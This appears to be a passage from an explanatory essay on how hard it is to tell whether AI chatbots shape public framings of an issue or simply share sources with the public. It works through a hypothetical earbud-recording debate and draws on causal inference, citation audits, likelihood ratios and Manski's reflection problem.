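# Shared sources and the problem of attributing public framings to AI chatbots

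## What does it mean for a chatbot to influence how the public frames an issue?

AI chatbots answer questions in ordinary language using a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce similar text. People ask them about public disputes, and any answer has to frame the dispute in some way. Journalists, politicians and people posting online also frame disputes. When chatbots' framing matches the public's, chatbots may have shaped public opinion, but the two would also match if both had taken their framing from the same news reports, encyclopedia articles and expert commentary.

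Suppose a company starts selling earbuds that record and transcribe every conversation within a few metres of the wearer. Three months after the launch, a researcher asks several chatbots what the debate about the earbuds is about, and reads newspaper opinion columns and readers' letters from the same weeks. Both the chatbots and the newspaper pieces describe the debate as one about consent, because the people around the wearer never agreed to be recorded. We need to define "framing" and "influence" before we can say whether the newspapers' description came from the chatbots.

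### Framing, topic, opinion and word

The communication scholar Robert Entman gave an often-cited definition of framing in *Framing* (1993). On his account, a writer frames an issue by selecting certain parts of it and making them more "salient", or easier to notice and remember, so that the text favours a certain view of the problem, its cause, its moral character or its remedy. A text need not do all four. His example was the cold war frame in American foreign news, which picked out events such as civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

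Under the consent framing, the problem is that the earbuds record people who have not agreed. Responsibility falls on the wearer, or on a manufacturer that switched recording on by default, and possible remedies include an audible signal or a duty to ask. A columnist who writes about deaf people finally able to follow a dinner conversation is using an access framing for the same product, with a different problem and remedy. Entman argued that what a framing omits may matter as much as what it includes, and the consent framing omits the deaf wearer.

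Two texts can share a topic without sharing a framing. *Media Framing through the Lens of Event-Centric Narratives* (2024) notes that an article about immigration labeled "economic" can present immigrants as either a boost to the economy or a drain on it. Similarly, a researcher who labels both the chatbots' answers and the newspaper columns "privacy" has shown only that they share a topic.

An opinion is also different from a framing. Entman cites survey research by Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. The framing evidently influenced people's opinions but didn't fully determine them, since a committed civil libertarian might reject testing under either wording. Similarly, two letter writers may both frame the earbuds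 as a matter of consent but disagree about what to do. One may want them banned because bystanders cannot consent, while the other thinks a flashing light is enough because it gives everyone the chance to object.

A framing is also not the same as a word. "Consent" can appear in a sentence about the cookie banner on the company's website without invoking the consent framing, and "nobody asked me" expresses that framing without the word. But Entman, following the sociologist William Gamson, noted that a frame can gain great power once it is encoded in an accepted term such as "affirmative action", because a speaker who avoids the term risks losing credibility or not being understood. Since words and framings partly overlap, word counts are a usable but rough proxy for framings.

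Researchers can therefore disagree about whether two texts share a framing. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026), a survey of how language technology researchers use such concepts, repeats an older judgment that framing is "notoriously slippery" to define. Some researchers assign broad labels (the widely used Media Frame Corpus has 15, including morality, economics, and health and safety), while others look for narrative roles such as hero and victim. Broad labels produce more matches than narrow ones, whether or not chatbots influenced the texts.

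### Where a chatbot's framing comes from

A chatbot's earliest source of framings is its training text. The model learns by predicting the next word in material such as books, websites and news archives, so framings common there become likely in its answers. The training data contains little or no text from after a date called the training cutoff.

Developers then train the model further on human ratings. People compare candidate answers, and the training makes the kind they preferred more likely. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes this technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as arguably the most common way to fit a model to what people want. The raters bring their own sense of what a fair description of a dispute looks like. They may also pass the work on to other AI models, a possibility that *Lessons from complexity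 theory for AI governance* (2025) lists among the ways one model's output can feed another's training. The model also receives standing instructions from the developer before the user's question. These may tell it, for example, to present several sides of a contested issue.

Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they search the web or read supplied documents while they answer. A closed-book answer is produced without retrieval and relies on the model's training and the prompt. The difference is large for a new product. A model whose training cutoff fell a year before the earbuds went on sale has learned nothing about them, but with retrieval it can repeat that morning's headlines.

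The last origin of a framing is the user. Someone who types "Can people record me without asking?" has framed the issue as one of consent, and a researcher who words the question that way may get the same framing back. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the framing of Chinese news headlines systematically changed four Chinese models' judgments of how misleading and severe the headlines were, and that supplying the article as context cut the bias in the severity judgments by 54 to 80 percent. The experiment measured ratings of headlines, so it is only indirect evidence of whether a chatbot adopts a user's framing in an open-ended answer.

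A chatbot's training text and the documents it retrieves are largely material that the public can also read, but its developer's instructions usually are not. If the consent framing had entered the chatbots through those instructions, a shared source would be a less plausible explanation of the match, although the people who wrote the instructions could also have picked up the framing from the news.

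### Influence as a counterfactual

The claim that a chatbot influenced how the public frames an issue is causal. It means that the public would have framed the issue differently, or framed it this way less often, if the chatbot had not said what it said. This compares the actual world with one that nobody can observe. Philosophers call such a comparison a counterfactual, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the best-known counterfactual theory of causation to David Lewis. In the theory's simplest form, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second.

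The definition includes "less often" because few framings have a single cause. Lewis allowed for chance in a similar way. In one example he inspired, a dial sets the probability that a bomb will explode. If someone turns the dial up and the bomb explodes, they helped cause the explosion, even though it might have happened anyway. In the same sense, chatbots that raise the share of letters about consent have influenced the letters page, even if some readers would have written about consent regardless.

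Lewis also held the past fixed when comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that a digital-rights group published a report on the earbuds in launch week, and that both the chatbots and the columnists drew on it. If the chatbots had not talked of consent, the report would still have come out and the columnists would still have read it. Lewis's rule excludes the inference that there could have been no such report, and so no talk of consent in the columns. Since only the chatbots' answers change in the comparison, the columns do not depend on the chatbots at all.

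Any claim of influence also needs to specify what would have happened instead of the actual answers. The chatbots might have used the access framing, refused to discuss the earbuds, or not existed. If people without a chatbot would have found the rights group's report through a search engine, removing the chatbots would change little, whereas having them all stress access might change a good deal. A related difficulty is what philosophers call preemption, where one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. A columnist may really have taken the framing from a chatbot on Monday, even though a radio programme would have given her the same framing on Tuesday. The chatbot is then part of how she came to write the column, but it made no difference to how she framed the dispute.

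Chatbots' influence on how the public frames issues matters in practice to anyone who wants to guide AI systems by public values. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out that developers train models on human preferences as if these were independent of the models, although the models may already have shaped them. Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and $N-1$ users, all estimating the same unknown quantity. The adviser gives the users' beliefs a weight $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the adviser's summary a weight $\lambda_2$. Users treat the summary as new evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. If $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ exceeds 1, the group's belief fails to settle on the truth. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1.

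The users in this model never talk to one another, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge opposing forces such as fact-checking. The result therefore shows how a loop could go wrong, not that any actual public is caught in one. Tomašev and colleagues built a richer model, in which an assistant's picture of its user follows the user's values while those values drift towards the picture. There too, a strong fixed pull can hold people to values that no longer suit their circumstances. None of this assumes that public opinion was free of outside influence before chatbots. Entman asked in 1993 what "true" public opinion could be if political elites choose the frames. The narrower worry is that a developer might consult the public about the earbuds, hear "consent", and mistake a framing that came from its own product for an independent judgment.

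### Five explanations of a match

Two events are positively correlated when they occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that such a correlation has a causal explanation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) lists three options: event A causes event B, B causes A, or some earlier event causes both. For the earbuds, these are the first three explanations below. The other two cover cases outside the principle.

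1. The chatbots influenced the public. Columnists and letter writers took up the consent framing from a chatbot, or from somebody who had.
2. The public's text shaped the chatbots. People were already writing about consent, and the chatbots picked it up through training or retrieval.
3. Both drew on a common source, meaning material such as news reports, Wikipedia articles or expert commentary that reaches both the chatbot and the public. The rights group's report would do.
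4. People published pasted text, that is, chatbot output that a person publishes as their own. Some of the letters are chatbot answers with a name at the bottom.
5. The match is chance. If five framings were equally available and each side settled on one at random, they would coincide one time in five.

Text pasted from a chatbot needs its own entry because a cause and its effect have to be distinct events. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, typing "Lew" is part of typing "Lewis", not a cause of it. Similarly, a researcher who compares chatbot answers with pasted letters is comparing one set of chatbot text with another. The chatbot certainly produced the letter's wording, but the letter isn't evidence that its sender has come to think of the earbuds in terms of consent. It may still influence people who read it in the newspaper.

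There is no sharp line between chance and a common source. Entman described culture as a stock of commonly invoked frames, and consent, familiar from medicine and data protection, belongs to that stock. Two writers could each apply it to the earbuds without having any document in common. Their agreement would be a coincidence, but one that the shared stock made likely. A single match on a single issue is also not a correlation. Fish and chips and tempura both descend from a dish of the medieval Moors, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count them as an instance of Reichenbach's principle because no probabilities are involved. To find a correlation, the researcher would need many disputes, some that chatbots present in terms of consent and some that they do not.

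The explanations can also be true together. Suppose the rights group's report alone would have led 30 in every 100 letters to use the consent framing, and chatbots' repetition of it raised the number to 40. The chatbots amplified a framing that was already spreading, but they account for only 10 letters in 100, so crediting them with all 40 would overstate their influence fourfold. Influence can also be circular, because chatbot output changes what people write and developers later train new models on that writing.

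### The causal diagram

A causal diagram of the earbuds case has three points: the source, the chatbots and the public. One arrow runs from the source to the chatbots, because the report reached them through training or retrieval. Another runs from the source to the public, because people read the report or the news about it. The disputed arrow runs from the chatbots to the public. Even without that arrow, the chatbots and the public are connected through the source by what statisticians call a backdoor path. Earlier public discussion can play the same role as the source, since it reaches the chatbots and also shapes what the public writes later.

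Reichenbach's example shows how such a path creates a correlation. The leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre troupe eat at the same restaurants, where the food is tainted on one night in ten. Each falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17 percent of nights overall. Neither infects the other, yet both are ill on 7.3 percent of nights, compared with about 2.9 percent if their illnesses were unrelated. The correlation disappears when nights with tainted food and nights without it are considered separately.

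Confounding is the distortion that a backdoor path causes in an estimate of a causal effect. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) gives the formal version. Let $A$ be 1 for disputes that chatbots present in terms of consent and 0 for the rest, and let $Y$ be the share of public texts that use that framing. Write $Y_1$ for what the share would be if the chatbots used the framing and $Y_0$ for what it would be if they did not. Confounding is absent when these potential shares are statistically independent of $A$, so that knowing what the chatbots said does not help predict what the public would have said in either case. A common source violates this condition. Where a rights group has campaigned hard on consent, the chatbots are more likely to mention it, and the public would have talked about it anyway. Common-source confounding is the error of mistaking the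 resulting match for influence.

If researchers could measure a set of background factors $S$ that blocks every backdoor path, they could recover the average effect by comparing disputes with the same background and then averaging over backgrounds:

$$E(Y_1)-E(Y_0)=\sum_s\{E(Y\mid A=1,s)-E(Y\mid A=0,s)\}\,\mathrm{pr}(s)$$

If $S$ includes news stories that journalists wrote after consulting a chatbot, adjusting for it would remove part of the influence in question, because those stories are one way chatbots influence the public. The formula also assumes that chatbots' answers in one case do not affect what happens in another. That assumption fails badly if the cases are individual people, because a reader who has never used a chatbot can pick up the framing from a columnist who has. The assumption is safer if each case is a whole dispute, although disputes can still affect one another.

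VanderWeele and Shpitser add that researchers usually cannot tell from data alone whether confounding is present without an experiment or strong assumptions. In the earbuds case, one such assumption would be that the researcher had found every report, article and post through which the consent framing could have reached both sides.

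## How far do chatbots and the public draw on the same sources?

A common source can explain the match over the earbuds only if the same material reached both the chatbots and the people writing to the newspapers. For most public issues, that is very likely. Chatbots and the public both rely on Wikipedia and large, popular websites. But chatbots differ in the sources they choose, and researchers have measured chatbots' use of sources far better than the public's.

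### What goes into training

Developers disclose little about their training text, though EU law now requires them to publish a summary of it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It lists the categories of sites OpenAI crawled, such as technical repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites", but doesn't give each category's share. It names neither Wikipedia nor any news outlet. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) also lists categories. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that grades these summaries, gives OpenAI's a D+ for usefulness.

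Older datasets are better documented. In C4, Google's filtered copy of Common Crawl, Wikipedia was the second-largest site, behind a patent database, and journalism was among the best-represented industries. The computer scientist Nick Vincent notes that developers have also used Reddit scores to decide which web pages are good enough to train on, so members of the public helped choose the training text through their votes. He adds that developers sometimes remove Wikipedia from training data in order to test models on it, so not every model is trained on it.

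AI companies license some of the material their chatbots use. Reddit has licensed its data to both OpenAI and Google for a reported $60 million to $70 million each, according to *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026), an article in the online magazine Lawfare. OpenAI says its partnerships may give it the right to display a partner's content to users, access to unpublished material such as archives, or both. If ChatGPT displays a newspaper article, the paper's readers may have seen it too, but an unpublished archive cannot have directly shaped the readers' letters.

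Many publishers refuse access to some AI platforms. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, tracked 8,082 news and media sites and found that 3,224 had at some point blocked at least one of five AI platforms from looking up their pages. Newspapers made up 26 percent of the sites but 47 to 96 percent of those that blocked, depending on the platform.

### What chatbots cite when they search

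Retrieval leaves better evidence of a chatbot's sources than training does, because chatbots usually link to the pages they found. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) analysed 366,087 links from real users' conversations with 12 OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models between March and May 2025. Only 9 percent led to news outlets. However, the users asked about a wide range of topics, including software and sport, so the share may be higher for questions about public disputes.

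In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put the same 11,000 questions to several systems. The questions came from real Google searches made around 2018. The table compares GPT-4o-mini (an older, small OpenAI model) with web search, the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results, and the ordinary Google results.

| | GPT-4o-mini with search | Google AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results |
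|---|---|---|---|
| Questions for which Wikipedia appeared | 49% | 28% | 81% |
| Share of links to encyclopedias and reference sites | 27.3% | about 10% | about 10% |
| Share of links to news outlets | 7.2% | about 2% | about 2% |
| Share of links to social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 13.4% |

Google produced an AI Overview for only 57.8 percent of the questions, which may partly explain the low Wikipedia figure for AI Overviews. Huang and colleagues also compared each system's 100 most-cited sites with those in ordinary Google results, dividing the number of sites on both lists by the number on either. The overlap was 68 percent for AI Overviews and 25 percent for GPT-4o-mini, or about 81 and 40 shared sites out of 100.

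The overlap is smaller for individual questions. On health questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that AI Overviews cited 44.4 percent of the pages in Google's top five results. The ordinary results came more often from academic health systems and government services, while the AI Overviews drew more on commercial health publishers.

*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), a larger audit, collected 2.8 million Google results from 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. AI answers linked to the 1,000 most-visited websites significantly more often than ordinary results did, and the answers varied less in content. Linking to popular sites more often makes a shared source more likely, since columnists and letter writers are most likely to have read those sites.

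Zhou and colleagues counted the visits that ordinary search and five AI platforms sent to news and media sites in 2025. Newspapers received 23.6 percent of the visits from ordinary search but only 6 to 13 percent of those from the AI platforms. Academic journals received 1.7 percent from ordinary search and 10 to 16 percent from the AI platforms, while organisations and foundations received 10.9 percent and 22 to 34 percent. The largest fifth of the sites got roughly 95 percent of the visits from either kind of search. These figures leave out people who read the AI's answer without clicking a link, so they don't directly measure which sources the answers drew on.

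### What the public and journalists read

Web traffic gives a rough picture of the public's reading. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) grouped news sites by owner and estimated each owner's share of visits. Across the 42 countries with the best data, the median share was 29 percent for the largest owner and 72 percent for the largest four combined. In the UK, the BBC had 40 percent. Anyone who typed the 11,000 questions covered by the table above into Google would have found Wikipedia on the first page for four out of five of them, and Reddit for 42 percent.

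People also get news from chatbots, but chatbots are still a minor source. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 surveys in which 7 percent of news consumers worldwide, and 15 percent of those under 25, used a chatbot for news each week.

None of this shows which framings people took from what they read. Traffic data also omit television, radio and conversation, and they don't show that outlets often get their material from the same sources. News agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press sell the same report to many outlets, which may print it almost unchanged. Press officers send the same release to many newsrooms. Reporters on deadline tend to call experts who are easy to reach and speak clearly, so the same few people can be quoted in rival papers. If the digital-rights group's director told reporters at six newspapers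 that the earbuds were "a consent problem", someone who read the phrase in all six could assume that each reporter had come up with it independently.

Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9 percent of new articles were partly or wholly AI-generated. So a news report that reached both the chatbots and the public may contain wording from an earlier chatbot answer.

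### Why lists of links understate the overlap

Suppose the rights group issues a press release with its report. A news agency writes a story from the release, which a regional newspaper prints, and a law firm paraphrases the release on its blog. A letter writer reads the newspaper, while a chatbot retrieves and cites the blog. Comparing the chatbot's links with the letter writer's reading would show no page or website in common, even though the chatbot and the letter writer both took the consent framing from the same release.

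Suzgun and colleagues found evidence that information does travel this way. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on each day's BBC stories in six languages. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC but answered 90.4 percent of the questions correctly, and GPT-5 cited it in 0.2 percent of answers and got 85 percent right. Some of these correct answers were informed guesses, since models tested without search still scored 51 to 61 percent. The rest came from other pages that reported the same facts. Framings may spread less reliably than facts, because each writer who retells a story can change the emphasis, but news agency copy and press releases often carry both.

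Lists of links also leave out what the model learned in training, which it can repeat without citing anything. But they also overstate the overlap. Reddit appears in both the chatbots' citations and the public's search results, though the chatbot and the reader may have seen different discussions there. Even people who read the same Wikipedia article can come away with different framings.

### Why several chatbots are not several witnesses

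Finding the consent framing in five chatbots rather than one gives a researcher stronger evidence about what chatbots say. But it does little to show that the framing originated with chatbots, because all five may have got it from the same source.

For each country, Carragher ranked news outlets by how often each of five AI systems cited them, and again by how many visits they received. The typical correlation between a system's ranking and the visitor ranking was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. If two systems resembled each other only because both favoured popular outlets, their rankings should correlate at about $0.51 \times 0.51 \approx 0.26$. The actual correlation was 0.65, so popularity accounts for less than half of the agreement.

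Carragher doesn't explain the rest. The systems may have learned from similar text or may use similar search indexes, and the same publishers may have blocked several of them. Developers also train models on other models' output. OpenAI generated some of Astra's training data with GPT-5.6, two earlier models and unnamed third-party models.

Correlation between chatbots can greatly reduce the evidence they provide together. If $n$ equally noisy measurements have a correlation of $r$ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of $n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent ones. Five chatbots with a correlation of 0.65 would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. This is only an illustration, because Carragher's figure of 0.65 describes the choice of outlets, and nobody has shown that framings correlate to the same degree.

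Chatbots can also make the same error for this reason. Suzgun and colleagues found that all six chatbots did worst on questions from BBC Hindi, for which they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. In one case, the figure for Indians' share of the world's merchant mariners was 7 percent in the BBC article but 10 to 12 percent in English-language sources. Similar wrong answers recurred across all four companies' models, which Suzgun and colleagues attribute to a shared weakness in retrieval.

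### Where the overlap breaks down

Other results point to larger differences between chatbots. Yang scored the similarity of the news outlets that models cited, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical proportions. Pairs of models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, while pairs from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most, Perplexity's models cited the BBC most, and Google's models cited the Indiatimes website most. These differences are compatible with Carragher's finding, since two systems can rank outlets in a similar order but cite them in very different proportions. Links to different outlets can also lead to the same text when one outlet prints a story supplied by Reuters.

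The sources chatbots cite also depend on the language of the question. In Carragher's analysis, questions in Russian drew 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state-controlled media as questions in English did, and questions in Mandarin drew 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state-controlled media. A researcher who queries chatbots in English may therefore miss the sources behind the answers that Russian speakers receive.

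Companies can also change a chatbot's sources without telling anyone. Klonick and DiResta use the term "invisible source skew" for cases where routine product decisions gradually alter what an AI system draws on. Their main example is Reddit, whose share of ChatGPT's citations fell from roughly 10 percent to around 2 percent in September 2025. That share fell again in August 2026, from an average of 3.83 percent to 0.52 percent, according to the analytics company Promptwatch. OpenAI explained neither drop. Outside analysts linked the first to a change in how many results Google returned per search, but at least one firm doubted that this could explain the whole drop.

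In other cases the source stops changing. Klonick and DiResta report that Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, appears not to have updated an article since April 2026, although AI systems still cite it. Companies also decide whether to show an AI answer. When Aral and colleagues ran identical searches in 2024 and 2025, the share of Covid queries that Google answered with AI rose from 1 percent to 66 percent.

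For the earbuds, an audit in October may therefore misdescribe the sources the chatbots used in launch week. A researcher would need answers and links saved that week from the products people were using.

Even when a chatbot uses the same sources as the public, it can shift the emphasis. Huang and colleagues split AI summaries into single factual statements and estimated how well each cited source supported them. In Google's AI Overviews, support from sources with a negative tone was 13.8 percentage points below average, and support from social media and forums was 22.1 points below. Support from Wikipedia was 5.4 points above average. A summary that cites both an angry forum thread about a pair of earbuds and a calm encyclopedia entry may therefore mostly reflect the encyclopedia entry. Huang and colleagues did not judge whether the underrepresented sources deserved more space, since some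 may have been redundant or wrong.

They also found 40 percent less tentative language, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", in GPT-4o-mini's answers with search than in its closed-book answers. This comparison didn't include the chatbot's sources, so it doesn't show that the chatbot removed doubts they had expressed.

### Influence through selection

A chatbot can therefore influence how the public frames an issue without originating any ideas. Entman's definition of framing includes selection. Suppose that half of the launch-week coverage of the earbuds is about consent and half is about access for deaf people, and that 50 out of 100 readers using an ordinary search engine would come away with the consent framing. If chatbots mostly summarise the consent articles and 70 out of 100 of their users come away with that framing, the chatbots have changed how 20 people see the dispute, even though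 every idea in their answers came from a newspaper.

This kind of influence is plausible partly because few people check the sources. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1 percent of visits. In the remaining visits, users could learn what the summary left out only if they found it elsewhere.

The citation audits cannot show how often such selection changes the public's framing, because they did not record how anyone described an issue afterwards. They recorded what AI systems cited and wrote, or where those systems sent visitors.

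## How much does a matching framing prove?

Because chatbots and the public share so many sources, the consent framing could easily have appeared in both the chatbots' answers and the newspapers without any influence between them. A match is evidence of influence only if it is more probable with influence than without it. The likelihood ratio expresses how many times more probable it is:

$$LR=\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{influence})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{no influence})}$$

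"No influence" covers every other explanation of the match, including a common source, pasted text and chance. A likelihood ratio of 1 means the match should not change anyone's mind. For any other ratio, the researcher converts their earlier belief into odds and multiplies them by the ratio.

The numerator is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and the ratio can't exceed $1/P(\text{match}\mid\text{no influence})$. If there was an 80 percent chance of a match without any influence, the ratio is at most 1.25, however persuasive the chatbots are.

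### A common framing and a rare one

Suppose a researcher initially sees a 20 percent chance that chatbots influenced the debate about the earbuds, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The consent framing dominates the news coverage, so a match is likely with or without influence. Now suppose the chatbots also use a framing that hardly any journalist has used, which treats the recordings as litter that wearers leave behind and should clean up. Most unusual framings never catch on, so a match is far from certain even if chatbots influence people, but it is very unlikely if they don't. The table gives illustrative numbers for both framings.

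| | Consent (common) | Litter (rare) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a match with influence | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Probability of a match without influence | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.125 | 20 |
| Highest possible ratio | 1.25 | 50 |
| Probability of influence before looking | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of influence after a match | 22% | 83% |
| Probability of influence after no match | 11% | 13% |

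Finding the consent framing on both sides raises the probability of influence by only about two percentage points. Even if influence guaranteed a match, finding one would raise the probability only to 24 percent. Failing to find a match would be more informative, since it would halve the odds of influence.

The litter framing provides much stronger evidence, but its strength depends almost entirely on the figure of 0.02. Nobody can observe how often the public would have adopted the framing without chatbots, so the researcher has to estimate it from the sources they know about. If a popular radio programme had also compared the recordings to litter, the right figure might be 0.2, which would reduce the ratio to 2 and the probability of influence from 83 percent to 33 percent. The figure would be lower than 0.02 if someone could show that no human had ever used the framing.

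These probabilities are also about whether chatbots had any influence, not how much. Even if there is an 83 percent chance that chatbots helped spread the litter framing, they may have affected only two letters.

Many weak matches could add up to strong evidence. Ten disputes with a ratio of 1.125 each would give a combined ratio of about 3.2, which would raise the probability from 20 to 45 percent. But the ratios can be multiplied only if the matches are independent once we know whether there was influence. They are not independent when the same news agencies and campaign groups supply the framings for several disputes, because a shared source in one makes a shared source in the others more likely.

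### Searching through hundreds of framings

The calculation for the litter framing assumed that the researcher picked it before looking for a match. Suppose instead that they check 300 equally rare framings and report the ones that match. Without any influence, each has a 2 percent chance of matching, so the researcher should expect about six matches and has a 99.8 percent chance of finding at least one. Knowing only that some rare framing appears on both sides is therefore almost no evidence of influence.

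The search changes how plausible influence was beforehand for any single framing, but not how probable a match is. If chatbots had spread a fifth of the 300 framings, 24 of those 60 would match, along with about 5 of the other 240. About 83 percent of the matches would then be genuine, as in the table. But it would be strange to believe that chatbots had spread 60 framings from a list the researcher compiled without any reason to suspect them. If chatbots had spread only three, about 1.2 matches would come from influence and 5.9 would not, so only 17 percent of the matches would be genuine.

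Researchers can help readers judge how much a match proves by naming the framings before they look at the public's texts and by reporting the ones that failed to match. The number of framings listed may still understate how many possible matches were tried, because someone who defines the litter framing after reading both sets of texts has in effect tried several definitions.

A common check on this kind of search is to find matches in half of the data and test them on the other half. That would weed out coincidences, but not matches that come from a common source. If the chatbots and the letter writers both took a framing from the rights group's report, it will match in both halves.

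### Why controlling for coverage is not enough

Researchers can adjust for news coverage by comparing disputes that received the same coverage. They usually do this with a regression, which estimates how much one quantity changes with another while holding other measured quantities fixed.

The method works if the measure of coverage is perfect. To see what happens when it isn't, let $S$ be how strongly the sources in a dispute favour the consent framing. Let $C$ be how much the chatbots use the framing, $P$ how much the public uses it, and $M$ the researcher's measure of coverage, such as a count of articles in a newspaper archive. Suppose that

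$$C=S+e_C,\qquad P=S+e_P,\qquad M=S+e_M,$$

where $S$ has a variance of 1 and the three $e$ terms are independent random noise, each also with a variance of 1. The chatbots don't appear in the equation for the public, so their true influence is zero.

Without a control, the coefficient on the chatbots is the covariance of $C$ and $P$ divided by the variance of $C$, or 1/2. A researcher would conclude that each extra unit of chatbot framing produces half a unit of public framing. When the regression includes the measure of coverage, the coefficients $b$ on the chatbots and $m$ on coverage have to satisfy

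$$2b+m=1,\qquad b+2m=1.$$

Both coefficients are 1/3. Controlling for coverage has removed only a third of the false effect.

The control fails because two disputes with the same score on the researcher's measure can have received different coverage. The archive may omit radio, press releases and law firm blogs, any of which could have carried the framing. The chatbots' answers also imperfectly reflect what the sources contained, so they still help predict what the public wrote, and the regression attributes that predictive power to the chatbots' influence.

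A better measure reduces the error. If the measure's noise has variance $v$, the false coefficient is $v/(1+2v)$, which falls to 1/11 when 90 percent of the variation in the measure is real. Averaging ten measures with independent errors would reduce it to 1/12, but averaging ten newspaper archives that all omit radio would not, because they share that error.

The problem gets worse if chatbots reflect the coverage more accurately than the researcher's archive does, which is plausible for a chatbot that searches the web. If the noise in the chatbots' framing has a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the false coefficient with the control is 2/3. A chatbot that summarised the news accurately would therefore look more influential than one that summarised it badly, even if neither had influenced anyone.

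Collecting more data doesn't help either, because a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without removing its bias. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) found in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* that this kind of analysis produces the most false positives when samples are large and measures are moderately reliable, with error rates in some cases approaching 100 percent. In the example above, a standard significance test would wrongly detect influence about one time in three with 20 disputes, and more than nine times in ten with 100.

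Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which explicitly represent the error in each measure. For news coverage, such a model would need either several measures with unrelated errors or a trustworthy estimate of how noisy a single measure is.

### The reflection problem

Economists met a version of this difficulty when they tried to find out whether people imitate those around them. Pupils in the same school tend to get similar results, which could be because they influence one another or because they have the same teachers and often similar families. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called the problem of inferring a group's influence from its members' behaviour the reflection problem, after a person's reflection in a mirror. In a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), Manski asked whether the image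 causes the person's movements, reflects them, or moves with the person in response to some common external stimulus. An observer would need to know something about optics and human behaviour to answer this, no matter how many people they watched in front of mirrors.

These three options correspond to influence, the public's text shaping the chatbots, and a common source. In *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (2000), Manski used "correlated effects" for cases where people in a group behave alike because they have similar characteristics or face similar institutions. Readers who all saw the same agency story about the earbuds would be an example.

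The mathematics shows why observation alone can't separate the possibilities. Manski's 1991 working-paper version of *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* uses a linear model, which we can apply to letter writers in different towns. Suppose that everyone in a town sees the same amount of consent coverage, $z$, and that a town's average use of the framing is $\bar{y}$. Each person's expected use is

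$$y=\beta\bar{y}+\gamma z,$$

where $\beta$ is the influence of other people in the town and $\gamma$ is the effect of coverage. Averaging over the town and solving gives $\bar{y}=\gamma z/(1-\beta)$. If the researcher finds that use of the framing rises by 0.6 for each unit of coverage, people may be ignoring one another completely ($\beta=0$, $\gamma=0.6$). Or half of each person's use may be passed on from others ($\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=0.3$). Both produce exactly the same data.

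If the chatbots only summarised what people in the town were writing, their answers would take the place of $\bar{y}$, and $\beta$ would be the chatbots' influence. Real chatbots also draw on other material and follow developers' instructions, so their answers differ from the public's average. This makes the problem less severe than Manski's, but the difference helps to estimate $\beta$ only if its source doesn't also affect the public directly.

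Manski found that the researcher can estimate $\beta$ only in special circumstances, such as when people in the same group differ in their exposure to coverage in suitable ways. The researcher also has to know who belongs to which group. In any sample, people's use of a framing rises one for one with the average use in their group, even if the researcher groups people by the first letter of their surnames, because the average is calculated from the members' own use. Such data therefore can't disprove the claim that people with the same surname initial influence one another.

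The same uncertainty arises when two things affect each other, as chatbots and the public may. Manski gives the example of a 1975 study in which the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution in the United States might have prevented about eight murders. But murder rates can also affect how severely courts punish murderers. A National Research Council panel later judged the evidence inadequate for any substantive conclusion about deterrence.

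Researchers can avoid the reflection problem by assuming more about how influence works, for example that people respond after a known delay to what others did, but their conclusion is then only as credible as the assumption. Manski instead urged economists to run more experiments and to ask people directly about their preferences and expectations. A researcher could ask letter writers where they got the consent framing, though many might not remember or might never have known.

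### Similar people choose similar chatbots

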